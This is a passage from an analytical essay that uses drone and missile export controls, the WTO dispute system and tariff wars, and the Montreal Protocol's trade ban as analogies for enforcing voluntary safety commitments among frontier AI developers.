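By 2018 some critics thought the old policy had achieved nothing. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) said the policy had failed to control the spread of armed drones and had damaged the credibility of the whole regime. But refusals would have achieved nothing only if outside suppliers had replaced the refused sales with others that did at least as much harm.

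Suppose an American sale would do 100 units of harm, and an outsider's sale to the same buyer would do 120 because it comes with fewer conditions. If the outsider has a 50% chance of making the sale, an American refusal leads to 60 units of expected harm, preventing 40. If the chance is 90%, the expected harm is 108, which is more than the American sale would do. The break-even point is about 83%. If the outsider's drones are poor enough to do only 80 units of harm, a refusal prevents at least 20 units, even if the outsider is certain to make the sale.

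The four Middle Eastern buyers are good evidence that Chinese drones replaced American ones, but not that they were perfect substitutes. Jordan, for example, put its Chinese drones up for sale in 2019, only a few years after buying them. The figure of 11 customers for China's drones does not show how many asked the United States first, and some may have preferred a cheaper drone with fewer conditions even if American models had been available. Horowitz and colleagues also conclude that the restrictions left democratic allies at a disadvantage. If so, other suppliers did not fully make up for American restraint, although most people worried about proliferation would not consider keeping drones from democracies the main purpose of that restraint.

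CNAS finds that the United States rarely exported armed drones even after it relaxed its policy in 2020, which also casts doubt on the idea that the MTCR was the main obstacle to American sales. CNAS nevertheless blames the regime for helping Chinese and Turkish competitors to emerge. Turkey also attracted buyers with quick deliveries and its drones' success in several wars, advantages that a new interpretation of the MTCR could not give American sellers. The data end in September 2023, so they cannot show whether the 2025 change has had more effect.

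### A larger gain from selling and a smaller effect from refusing

The spread of drone technology gave members of the regime more to gain from abandoning restraint. As more governments wanted armed drones, a member that refused to sell them lost more revenue and influence, some of it to rivals. The chance of detection probably changed little, since large arms sales are hard to hide and the United States announces many of its own. The expected penalty stayed low throughout, and the regime had no procedure for penalizing the United States when it changed its policy.

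A seller's own share of the harm matters less in its decision if the buyer will probably get a drone anyway, because refusing then does little to protect the seller, as in the earlier illustration with 20 developers. The total harm from drones may still be large. *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse* (Schwartz, Chin and Bartos, 2025) argues that drones have made civil wars longer, deadlier and harder to end, and Drone Wars UK reports heavy civilian casualties from Turkish drones in Africa. Some AI developers' safety policies apply similar reasoning to rivals that release models without safeguards.

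### Long-range missiles

The controls may have worked better on the missiles they were designed for. Ford claimed that members had shown much more restraint than they would have without the regime, and that the worst missile proliferation came from North Korea, Iran and Chinese companies. He was defending a regime his government belonged to, and he offered no comparison with what would have happened without it. But some cases support him. Argentina, Egypt and Iraq worked together in the 1980s on the Condor II, a ballistic missile that relied on European technology. Tighter export controls hindered the project, and Argentina gave it up in the early 1990s under American pressure.

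Determined buyers could still turn to suppliers outside the export controls. North Korea sold missiles and missile technology to Iran and Pakistan, and both countries later built longer-range missiles. But buyers had fewer alternatives for missiles than for drones. A long-range ballistic missile needs powerful engines, precise guidance and parts that survive re-entry, whereas a slow drone can use a light aircraft engine and widely available electronics. Controls can delay a missile programme by denying it a few critical parts, even if they cannot stop it.

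### Whether other governments followed

Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that looser rules for drones could become a precedent for conventionally armed missiles. An argument like the one he feared appeared after the 2025 change. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, a think tank's proposal and not government policy, calls for "more radical reform" and says that selective exports of advanced American missiles, as well as drones, can help solve current security problems. According to Mondaq's *Critical Updates To Certain U.S. Export Controls For UAVs*, an August 2026 rule from the US Commerce Department eased exports of many smaller drones, partly because buyers could already get comparable ones elsewhere, but kept the controls on drones that can carry 500 kg for 300 km.

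Among the other members, Turkey has moved furthest into the heavier class. Drone Wars UK reports that Turkey has begun to sell the Akinci, which can carry about 1,500 kg, three times the Category I threshold. The American reinterpretation may have made such sales easier to defend. But Turkey was already exporting drones successfully and had customers who wanted larger ones, so it may well have sold the Akinci anyway.

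China has recently tightened some of its controls. *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, describes rules that took effect on 18 November. They are stricter for some higher-risk drones and parts, and simpler for products in wide civilian use. China's commerce ministry cited national security and the country's non-proliferation commitments. *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (The Moscow Times, 2026) reports that the new controls cover components Russia uses to build and operate Shahed attack drones, and that Ukraine welcomed them. Their effect will depend on how strictly China enforces them and whether Russia can find other suppliers.

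## The world trade system as membership grew and power spread

Unlike the missile regime, the world trade system has a penalty for a member that reinterprets its rules, and members can usually see when one of them breaks a promise. The system began in 1947, when 23 governments signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which limited their tariffs, or taxes on imports. The World Trade Organization (WTO) took over the agreement in 1995 and now has 166 members. Market power also spread over those decades, as more countries came to buy and sell enough for their trade policies to hurt others.

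### Why governments raise tariffs

A large country can make foreigners pay part of its tariffs. Suppose it puts a 20% tariff on a machine that sells for $100. Some of its buyers drop out, and because the country buys a large share of the machines, foreign makers cut their price to $90. The tariff adds $18, so buyers pay $108. Of the $18 the government collects, $10 comes from the foreign makers and $8 from its own buyers. A small country buys too little to move the world price, so its own buyers pay the whole tariff.

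When two large countries both do this, each can end up worse off than if neither had. *The Design of Trade Agreements* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2016) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma over the terms of trade, the price of a country's exports relative to its imports. The table illustrates it with invented payoffs, first for two equal countries and then for a large country and a small one.

| Tariffs | Equal countries: first | Equal countries: second | Unequal countries: large | Unequal countries: small |
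|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both low | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| High only in the first or large country | 12 | 5 | 13 | 5 |
| Both high | 7 | 7 | 11 | 4 |

When the two countries are equal, the first gains 2 by raising its tariffs. The second then does better to retaliate, which leaves both with 7. If the tariff war would be permanent, a discount factor of 0.4 is enough to make the first country keep its tariffs low. The small country, by contrast, loses another unit if it retaliates. The large one still gets 11, more than it had when both tariffs were low, so no amount of patience would make it hold back. Bagwell and Staiger cite arguments going back to the 1950s that a large enough country may prefer a tariff war to free trade.

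This holds even if governments are not maximising national income. Bagwell and Staiger's model lets them care about lobbies and voters as well, and tariffs are still higher than governments would want if each had to take account of the harm to the other. From that starting point, both can gain only if both cut tariffs. Bagwell, Bown and Staiger (2016), in *Is the WTO Passé?*, call this the oldest and most established of four explanations for trade agreements. Another explanation, which the model leaves out, is that governments sign treaties to protect themselves from pressure at home.

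It is uncertain how much a country gains from a tariff. When the United States raised tariffs in 2018 and 2019, the pre-tariff prices of most affected imports barely fell, so American buyers bore nearly all the cost. If that is typical, large countries gain less from tariffs than the theory suggests, and governments probably raise them more to help protected industries.

### From 23 governments to 166

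In GATT's early rounds, a country negotiated its tariff on a product mainly with the principal supplier, the country that exported the most of that product to it. The most-favoured-nation rule then required it to offer the same tariff to every other member. Bagwell and Staiger describe the agreements as a web of two-way exchanges that this rule made multilateral. Membership could therefore grow without every government having to bargain with every other.

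Equal treatment invites free riding, because a country can enjoy lower tariffs that others obtained by making concessions. Suppose a tariff cut is worth 10 units in total to exporting countries, and the importing country wants a concession in return that would take 3 units from the country making it. A principal supplier with 70% of the trade gains 7 units from the cut, so it will make the concession. If five countries each have 20% of the trade, each gains only 2 units, so none will make the concession alone. As in Snidal's account of declining hegemons, a deal is still possible, but more countries have to join it.

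Bagwell and Staiger (1997), in *An Economic Theory of GATT*, are less worried about free riding. They argue that reciprocity produces efficient agreements only when countries also treat all partners equally. In their theory, two countries that exchange concessions of equal value can leave world prices unchanged. Third countries then neither lose from the bargain nor gain much from it.

Later rounds relied more on general formulas for cutting tariffs. The Uruguay Round, which ended in 1994, had 123 participants and produced a package that each government had to accept almost in full. It also changed enforcement. Under GATT, the losing government could block a ruling, but since 1995 the WTO has adopted a panel's ruling unless every member, including the winner, objects. The loser can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats and needs three judges to hear a case. If the loser does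 not comply, the winner can ask for permission to withdraw trade benefits of equal value. The WTO imposes no fines, so the strength of the penalty depends on which member was harmed.

### Antigua's case against the United States

Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state that then had about 85,000 people, complained in March 2003 that American laws prevented its online gambling companies from serving American customers. The US trade representative's office gives a chronology of the dispute in *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*. In April 2005 the Appellate Body ruled that the United States had promised to open its market to gambling services. It accepted that three federal laws against remote gambling protected public morals, but found that the United States had not shown that it applied them equally to foreign and domestic companies that took bets on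 horse races. The United States had until April 2006 to comply, and in March 2007 a panel found that it had not.

Antigua then asked to withdraw benefits worth $3.443 billion a year, more than twice its annual economic output. It assumed that compliance would have opened the whole American market for remote gambling, whereas the United States argued that only horse racing should count. According to *The WTO Gambling Dispute*, from the American Society of International Law, the American estimate started from $47 million of Antiguan service exports in 2001. A majority of the three arbitrators agreed with the United States about horse racing. Their decision, the WTO's *United States* (2007), put the injury at $21 million a year, 0.6% of Antigua's figure.

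Retaliation is supposed to induce compliance, but the rules do not let it exceed the injury. In Antigua's dispute with the United States, the injury was about $250 a year for each Antiguan, which limited retaliation to about 7 cents a year for each American.

Antigua found it hard to retaliate even up to $21 million. It imported about $100 million of services a year from the United States, but its main service imports were transport, travel and insurance, which its residents and tourist industry needed. It considered acting against telecommunications companies, then found that the trade was worth only about $5 million and that its own customers would suffer more than the United States. The arbitrators recognised that retaliation can do more harm to a small, import-dependent country than to its target (see the last column of the table). They allowed Antigua to seek permission to suspend American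 intellectual property rights instead, for example by letting local companies sell American films without paying the owners.

IP-Watch's *WTO Antigua to retaliate against US by suspending IP rights protection* (2013) reports that Antigua received that permission in January 2013 and complained that the United States had never offered a settlement. IP-Watch's *Bark but no bite* (2014) indicates that Antigua had still not used the remedy 17 months later. In November 2016 it was again threatening to act, according to *The US should respect the WTO ruling on Antigua* (2017), an opinion column in the Guyanese newspaper Stabroek News.

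WTO retaliation also does not compensate for past losses. At $21 million a year, Antigua's losses between the 2006 compliance deadline and the 2013 authorisation to retaliate come to about $143 million, although Antigua could have applied for authorisation sooner. A government that breaks a rule for a few years and then complies may face no penalty.

The European Union had far more leverage when it challenged American steel tariffs. After the Appellate Body ruled against the tariffs in November 2003, the EU threatened duties on about $2.2 billion of American goods, and President George W. Bush withdrew the tariffs the following month. Bush said they had achieved their purpose, but the timing suggests the threat mattered.

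Antigua could not use that leverage, because only injured members may retaliate, and each only up to the amount of its own loss. In 2002 Mexico proposed letting members sell their right to retaliate, so that a small country could transfer it to a large one, but the other members did not adopt the idea. A larger membership therefore adds little to the penalty unless a treaty requires members to act together, as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did with its trade ban on non-members.

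### What research on compliance has found

By 2015 the dispute system had a good reputation, but Elsig (2015), in *WTO dispute settlement and the study of compliance*, described systematic research on compliance as "still in its infancy". Much of the existing research looks at politics inside the losing country. Spilker (2012), in *Compliance with WTO Dispute Rulings*, analysed how long governments took to comply in 96 cases and argued that the delay depends on the interaction between the dispute's complexity and the domestic industry it affects. Epstein, O'Halloran and Widsten (2009), in *Implementing the Agreement*, examined disputes involving 25 advanced industrialised countries and the European Union from 1970 to 2000. They found that compliance tended to be lower under left-leaning governments, which they expected to favour protection for domestic workers.

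These findings help explain how retaliation can work even when it is small relative to the whole economy. Retaliation gives exporters who would lose sales a reason to lobby for compliance, against the industry that benefits from the breach. Antigua bought too little from any American industry to create such a lobby.

The studies offer less evidence on breaches that nobody challenged. Governments usually bring cases they expect to win, which is one reason defendants lose so often. Kucik's *Understanding the Crisis in Geneva* covers 25 years of disputes and puts the average loss rate at 92%. The American rate was 89%, which does not suggest that judges treated the United States worse than other defendants. But the United States was the defendant in 154 cases, more than the EU and China combined, so it had more adverse rulings to resent.

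### China's accession and the Doha deadlock

China joined the WTO in December 2001 after 15 years of negotiations. It cut its own tariffs and gained the right to export at the most-favoured-nation tariffs that other members had agreed in the Uruguay Round. They had set those tariffs before they knew that an exporter of China's size would benefit from them. A member that wanted to raise one had to offer its partners compensation or accept that they would withdraw benefits in return. Staiger (2021), in *A World Trading System for the Twenty-First Century*, asks whether the system can adapt to a changed world economy. He attributes GATT's success partly to twentieth-century economic conditions, so its design may work less well under different ones.

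A month before China joined, members opened the Doha Round, whose aims included lower farm subsidies and tariffs. Any deal needed consensus, so a single member could block it and act as what Bostrom and colleagues call a spoiler. If each government independently had a 1% chance of objecting to a deal, all members of a group of 23 would accept it 79% of the time, compared with 19% for a group of 166.

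The Doha Round talks broke down in July 2008 within a core group of seven (the United States, the EU, Japan, Australia, Brazil, India and China), largely over how far developing countries could raise farm tariffs when imports surged. The seven would have faced the same disagreement without the other 146 members. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community had settled much of the farm dispute between themselves. By 2008, Brazil, India and China also had markets that others wanted access to, and could refuse terms they disliked.

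Members have still agreed on some new rules, including those on customs procedures in 2013 and fishing subsidies in 2022. Smaller groups also negotiate agreements, but they need every WTO member's consent to add them to the organization's rules. Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026) notes that the African, Caribbean and Pacific group has nothing positive to say about such agreements, even though two-thirds of its members have joined one on investment.

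### An appeal court without judges

The United States began blocking appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body well before 2019, and by December of that year too few judges remained to hear new appeals. A government that loses a case can now leave the ruling without legal force by filing an appeal that the body cannot hear. Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the WTO's director-general, says such a case "goes into the void", according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism* (2026). The EU says in EEAS's *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026) that since 11 December 2019 the WTO has not guaranteed a binding decision with a right of appeal.

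American officials say the Appellate Body broke the rules first. In USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), they argue that it departed from the text members had agreed, and that dispute settlement was never supposed to make new rules. Kucik found that the Appellate Body followed its own precedent 77% of the time and extended it 10% of the time. The extensions show that it did develop the law, but not whether it went too far. One ruling that angered the United States held in 2011 that majority state ownership does not by itself make a company a "public body" under the subsidy rules. This made it harder to impose duties in response to cheap supplies from Chinese state companies.

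WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that on 24 November Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the vacancies on its Appellate Body, and said that members have a duty to do so. The United States refused again, citing 56 examples of overreach between 2000 and 2019. Kanth (2026), in *WTO*, points out that in February the United States had appealed a ruling against some of its tax credits to the Appellate Body, even though it was blocking appointments to that body.

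Other governments have used the same escape. Indonesia did so in 2022 after the EU won a case against its ban on nickel ore exports. Okonjo-Iweala has urged Indonesia to join the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, which China, Brazil, the EU and other members created in 2020. Members of the arrangement promise to take appeals against one another to arbitrators. By March 2026 it had 61 members and had resolved two appeals, according to EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. The arrangement is a small version of the coalition that Snidal expected to take over from a declining leader, but it cannot restrain countries that have not joined, including the United States.

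Okonjo-Iweala rejects the idea that the system no longer works. In the two years to March 2026, members brought 22 new cases, accepted five panel reports without appeal and settled eight other disputes themselves. But members use the system less than they used to. They filed nearly 600 complaints in the WTO's first 25 years, or about 24 a year, compared with about eight a year during the paralysis, based on the Jakarta Post's figure of 55 new cases.

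### The tariffs of 2025

In April 2025 the United States introduced a 10% tariff on goods from nearly every country and announced higher rates for many of them. It cited a national emergency, but many of the rates exceeded the limits it had agreed to in the WTO, and they differed between members. The terms-of-trade account suggests that partners with large markets would retaliate.

China retaliated, and within days the additional tariffs introduced that year had reached 145% on Chinese goods and 125% on American ones. China also restricted exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers needed. In May the two governments cut the rates to 30% and 10%. Canada retaliated too, but dropped many of its tariffs in September. Japan accepted a 15% tariff on most of its exports without retaliating. The EU prepared duties on €93 billion of American goods and then suspended them. In July it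 accepted a 15% tariff on most of its exports and promised to remove its own tariffs on American industrial goods.

Market size alone cannot explain these responses, because the EU's market is far larger than Canada's and comparable to China's. But the EU and Japan depend on the United States for military protection, and the EU also wanted continued American support for Ukraine. The payoff table covers only trade, but a powerful country can make retaliation riskier by linking trade to other issues. China was less exposed to that pressure, and its rise had made it a trading partner able to punish the United States. In this case, the spread of market power strengthened the penalty for defection.

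After the breach, most governments kept their usual tariffs on one another, and no general tariff war followed. In late 2025, over 70% of world goods trade still took place on most-favoured-nation terms, down from about 80% before the breach. The difficulty Oye describes of punishing only the defector is less severe in trade, because a country can raise tariffs on one partner's goods without raising them on others'.

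In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law did not authorise the tariffs. The United States has since used other laws. Brazil's complaint in November concerns additional duties of 25% and 12.5%, which followed two American investigations. The United States objected to Brazil's first request for a panel, but WTO rules make a second request almost impossible to block. If Brazil wins, however, the United States can leave the dispute unresolved by appealing to an appeals body that no longer functions. Brazil could then retaliate without permission, but it might break the rules by doing so.

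### How much of the trouble comes from numbers

In March 2026, trade ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, and failed to agree on a declaration or a plan for reform (Nandi, *WTO's MC14 concludes without declaration as countries 'ran out of time'*, 2026). They also failed to renew a ban, in place since 1998, on tariffs on digital transmissions such as downloads. According to Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* (2026), the United States wanted a long extension and Brazil would accept only about two years. India had also resisted but eventually signalled that it might compromise. The ministers did adopt some smaller decisions, including one on integrating small economies into world trade (WAM, *MC14 concludes with adopted decisions, progress on key outstanding issues*, 2026), and sent five draft texts to Geneva for further talks (Cameroon Concord News, *Yaoundé*, 2026).

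The consensus rule gave all 166 members a veto in Yaoundé, but the dispute over digital tariffs was mainly between two large members, as was the 2008 dispute among the seven that failed to agree. The number of members able to insist on their own terms seems to have mattered more for new rules than the size of the membership. Trade β Blog's *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (2026) also blames key players, and says that universal pledges are worthless if those players do nothing.

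Growth in membership explains even less of the damage to existing rules. The United States disabled the Appellate Body by blocking appointments to it, against the wishes of 132 other members. Because appointments need consensus, it could have done the same in an organisation of 23 members. The US tariffs of 2025 were also one government's decision.

The two problems are connected because members that could not agree on new rules could not easily correct the Appellate Body's interpretations either, so a government that disliked an interpretation had few ways to change it. China's growth also gave the United States more reason to object to rules it had accepted when it was more dominant. The spread of power probably contributed to the American defection but did not make it inevitable, and other members facing the same competition from China have kept supporting the Appellate Body.

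### Why a dangerous AI release is harder to answer

A tariff is hard to hide, because customs officers must collect it and importers must pay it. Bagwell and Staiger suggest that negotiators would choose such transparent policies so that they can monitor compliance. Subsidies are harder to judge, as are product standards that favour local companies. A government can also lower a tariff again, although some of the businesses the tariff ruined will not return. Its trading partners can still retaliate, unlike a state that has disarmed.

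If an AI developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, others may notice as quickly as they would notice a tariff, but the release is permanent. A secret release to a few customers might go unnoticed. Other developers also can't usefully retaliate with a release of their own. Between equal countries in the payoff table, retaliation raises the victim's payoff from 5 to 7, but a second dangerous release would put more people at risk and might not harm the first developer. Other developers would need a different penalty, such as loss of customers or computing power, and it would have to be credible before the release.

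## The Montreal Protocol and its trade ban on non-members

The Montreal Protocol is an environmental treaty whose members agreed in advance to stop trading certain chemicals with states that did not join. These chemicals destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. A tonne of CFCs does much the same damage wherever it is released, so protecting the ozone layer is an additive good and states have a reason to free ride. Yet every member of the United Nations later ratified the agreement, which 24 countries negotiated in 1987, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*.

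### The 1987 terms

The original *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1990) required members to freeze their use of the main CFCs at the 1986 level. They then had to cut it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and to 50% from July 1998. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg per person a year could delay each step by ten years, as long as they stayed below that amount.

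The limits applied to both production and consumption, which the treaty defined as production plus imports minus exports. Limits on production alone would have let a member close its factories and import CFCs from a non-member. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) explains that limiting consumption as well reduced this "leakage" of production to non-members.

If members failed to reach consensus on tighter cuts, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of the members' consumption could also impose them on everyone. In the WTO, by contrast, one government can block a new rule. By 1998 the members had adjusted or amended the Protocol seven times. The original 50% cut in CFCs had become a complete phase-out, due by the end of 1995 in developed countries and by 2010 in the rest.

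### The trade ban and the fund

Under *Article 16* (UN Environment Programme Ozone Secretariat), the Montreal Protocol could take effect only once at least 11 parties, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, had ratified it. It met that threshold in time to take effect on 1 January 1989.

Members then had a year to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members. Under the original export rules, from 1993, developing members could not export the chemicals to non-members, while richer members could but had to count those exports as their own consumption. The amended text, in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, replaced these rules with a ban on exports to non-members by all members. It also treats a state that has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical as a non-member for trade in that chemical, so joining the treaty does not guarantee continued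 access.

The ban also covered imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Members considered banning goods made with CFCs that did not contain them, but experts judged this impractical. Members could exempt a non-member that reported its data if they found that it met all the limits, so the ban penalised failure to make the cuts.

A trade ban does little harm to a country that can make CFCs for a large home market. China and India were in this position, and their growing demand for refrigerators could have undone much of what richer countries achieved. In 1990 the members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay developing members' compliance costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Barrett reports that contributions had reached $2.27 billion by July 2007.

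### How joining comes to pay

Barrett (1997), in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, argues that a credible threat of trade sanctions can sustain full cooperation if the treaty also sets a minimum number of participants. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, give a simple version with five identical countries. They cite the Montreal Protocol as a treaty with a similar design, though they do not model CFCs.

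Each country can keep 5 units or spend them on a shared good that gives every country, itself included, 2 units of benefit. Free trade with each partner is worth another 3 units. If trade does not depend on contributing, a country always gains 3 units by keeping its money, whatever the others do. So nobody contributes, and each country gets 17 units, although each would get 22 if everyone contributed.

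Now suppose that countries which contribute trade freely only with one another, leaving the outsiders to trade among themselves.

| Other countries that have joined | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 17 |
| 1 | 7 | 16 |
| 2 | 12 | 15 |
| 3 | 17 | 14 |
| 4 | 22 | 13 |

Each time a country joins, outsiders each gain 2 units of benefit from the shared good but lose 3 units of trade, while members each gain 5 units. Once three of the five countries have joined, each of the other two does better by joining, but no country wants to join first.

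A threshold for entry into force removes that risk. If the treaty binds nobody until three countries have signed, an early signatory loses nothing when too few follow. Once three have signed, the other two gain by joining. The Montreal Protocol required 11 ratifications and two-thirds of consumption for the same reason.

Barrett and Dannenberg tested the effect of a threshold with students in groups of five. Under one rule, a single player could make trade conditional on contributing, and everyone then chose freely whether to contribute. Nineteen of 20 groups tried this, and 15 of them coordinated very successfully. Under the other rule, conditional trade needed three supporters, who then had to contribute. Again 19 groups tried it, and almost all succeeded. When free trade with each partner was worth only 1 unit, a player gained from joining only if all four others joined. All 20 groups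 tried the first rule, but fewer than half succeeded, compared with three-quarters under a rule that required four supporters. The number of groups that chose to bind their supporters is more informative than their success, which the binding made likely by design.

### What happens with more countries

Barrett and Dannenberg's formula also shows how the number of countries matters. Let s be what a country saves by not contributing and t the value of free trade with each partner. With n countries, joining pays when the number of others that have joined exceeds

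(n − 1)/2 + s/(2t).

With s = 3 and t = 3, this gives a threshold of 2.5 for five countries, as in the table. If t is only 0.5, the threshold rises to 5, but there are only four other countries, so the ban can't work. With 20 countries and t still at 0.5, the threshold is 12.5, so joining pays once 13 of the other 19 have joined. The ban can work in the larger group because an outsider has more trading partners to lose, while the saving from free riding stays the same.

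More countries strengthen the penalty only if they add to the market that an outsider would lose. If newcomers only divide up existing trade, so that free trade with all partners together is still worth 12 units, the tipping point is 62.5% of the other countries whether there are five countries or 20.

The threat also has to be believable. In the example, members lose as much from each broken trade link as outsiders do, much as Antigua would have hurt itself by taxing American services. According to Barrett, members of the Montreal Protocol had a reason to carry out the threat, because banning trade with non-member countries would stop CFC production from moving to those countries and undoing the members' cuts. He reports that members never had to impose the restrictions.

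Real countries also differ more than those in the example. *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?* (Eichner and Pethig, 2015) models two groups of countries that differ in fuel demand and environmental damage. In the model, an embargo on free riders can be unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive, depending partly on how much the groups differ.

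### Did the treaty change behaviour?

If the tipping argument is right, each ratification should have made others more likely. Wagner's *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (2016) looked for this effect in the timing of states' ratifications of the Montreal Protocol. In his model, the benefit of membership grows over time and each government repeatedly decides whether to join. Other states' membership can lead a government to join sooner, or to delay by making free riding more attractive. Barrett and Dannenberg summarise his result as showing that early ratifications caused later ones because of the trade restriction.

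Wagner's result supports the tipping argument, but ratification dates measure the trade ban's effect only indirectly. States also received stronger scientific evidence of the danger over the same years, and after 1990 poorer ones could expect money from the fund. Inferring influence from timing requires separating these common causes from the influence of one state's decision on another's.

*On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* offers a different explanation, drawing on work by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Reasonable substitutes for CFCs were available, scientists agreed about the cause, and most countries expected the benefits of action to exceed the costs. Some influential states would have benefited even from acting alone, which made them a privileged group in Olson's sense. By the reasoning of Downs and colleagues, these states' compliance would be weak evidence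 that the treaty was strong.

Barrett accepts much of this, calling the conditions "unusually favourable". The companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to make the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market as it closed the old one. DeSombre (2000) likewise calls the case "remarkably particular" in the subtitle of *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*. But Barrett maintains that the treaty made a huge difference and that protecting the ozone layer looks easy only in hindsight.

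The benefits to rich countries explain their own cuts well. They explain less well why countries that had used few CFCs gave up the chance to use more, since the fund and the trade ban changed the choice for those countries in particular. A later agreement, the Kigali Amendment, reused the design. It reduces the use of hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, and includes a similar trade measure, according to the Institute of Directors' *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*. Here too, though, manufacturers had substitutes to sell.

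### The CFC-11 emissions

Not everyone found the substitutes attractive enough to switch. In 2018, American scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical used to make foam, had risen years after the worldwide phase-out. The amount in the atmosphere was still falling, but more slowly than it would have if nobody were making more.

Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced much of the increase to eastern China. According to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*, stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan recorded spikes in CFC-11 when polluted air passed over them, and the spikes grew after 2012. Stations outside Asia showed no such change. The researchers then used weather data to simulate the pollution's path, as they explain in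 Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*.

Researchers estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more CFC-11 in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This was 40% to 60% of the global increase, which implies a global increase of roughly 12,000 to 17,500 tonnes a year. Nature Asia reports that the researchers thought the probable cause was new, unreported production and use, rather than old foam, which continues to release CFC-11 for decades.

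The study could not identify the industry responsible. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* notes that the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency and the New York Times had already reported that Chinese foam manufacturers were using the banned chemical. Chinese authorities had also closed some illegal production facilities. Later measurements from Gosan and Hateruma showed that eastern China's emissions had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, slightly below their 2008–2012 average.

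The stations detected the breach without access to Chinese factories or records. China's government punished the firms that broke the rules, once foreign scientists had made the emissions hard to ignore. The trade ban did not apply because China was a member of the treaty, and other members did not suspend its trading rights. But detection took about six years from the first increase and left around half of the global increase unexplained. The Conversation (2019) reports that the study exposed gaps in the networks that monitor regional emissions, so producers elsewhere may have gone unnoticed.

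### Which of these conditions frontier AI meets

The Montreal Protocol's trade ban depended on non-members wanting to trade the products it restricted. Frontier AI developers buy advanced chips from a few suppliers and sell access to their models in many countries, so governments could exclude those that don't comply from both markets, as some AI proposals suggest. A state that can make its own chips and has a large home market would be harder to exclude, as China and India were before the Protocol's Multilateral Fund was created. A trade ban also would not stop anyone from using an open-weight model already in circulation.

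Whether AI has a substitute depends on the norm. A developer that must test its models can still sell the ones that pass, much as CFC manufacturers could sell replacements. Under a norm against building models above some level of capability, a developer would have no comparable product to sell. It would lose those sales and so have more reason to defect.

The Montreal Protocol's design fits AI least well when it comes to detecting violations. Stations in other countries can measure CFC-11 because it drifts across borders, but a skipped safety test leaves no trace they could measure. Satellites may be able to find a large data centre without showing which safety tests its owner runs. Outsiders can examine a model once it is on sale, but any harm from its release may have begun by then.

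The ozone layer could withstand a six-year delay in discovering the breach because the harm built up gradually and the breach was small. Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* puts world production of ozone-depleting chemicals at about 1.2 million tons in 1986, so the additional 7,000 tonnes a year from eastern China were about 0.6% of that. If an AI developer published the weights of a dangerous model, even a one-day delay in discovering the breach could make it too late to contain.

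## Voluntary AI safety commitments and the clauses that depend on rivals' conduct

Members of the Montreal Protocol could refuse to trade with countries that stayed outside it. When AI developers made their first shared safety commitments in 2023, they had no comparable threat to use against outsiders and no inspectors to check on one another. The number of signatories still grew quickly, probably in part because signing placed so little burden on them.

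### Who signed and what they promised

Seven companies made commitments to the White House in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. Their eight promises included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting unreleased model weights and reporting publicly on safety.

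The wording of the commitments changed as more companies signed. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July version covered only models more powerful than the industry's current best, while the September version covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best. Under the July wording, a company well behind the frontier could have signed without taking on any duty for its next model.

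At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety policy that set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. Companies could choose their own thresholds, but the text made no exception for rivals' conduct. Four more companies have joined since.

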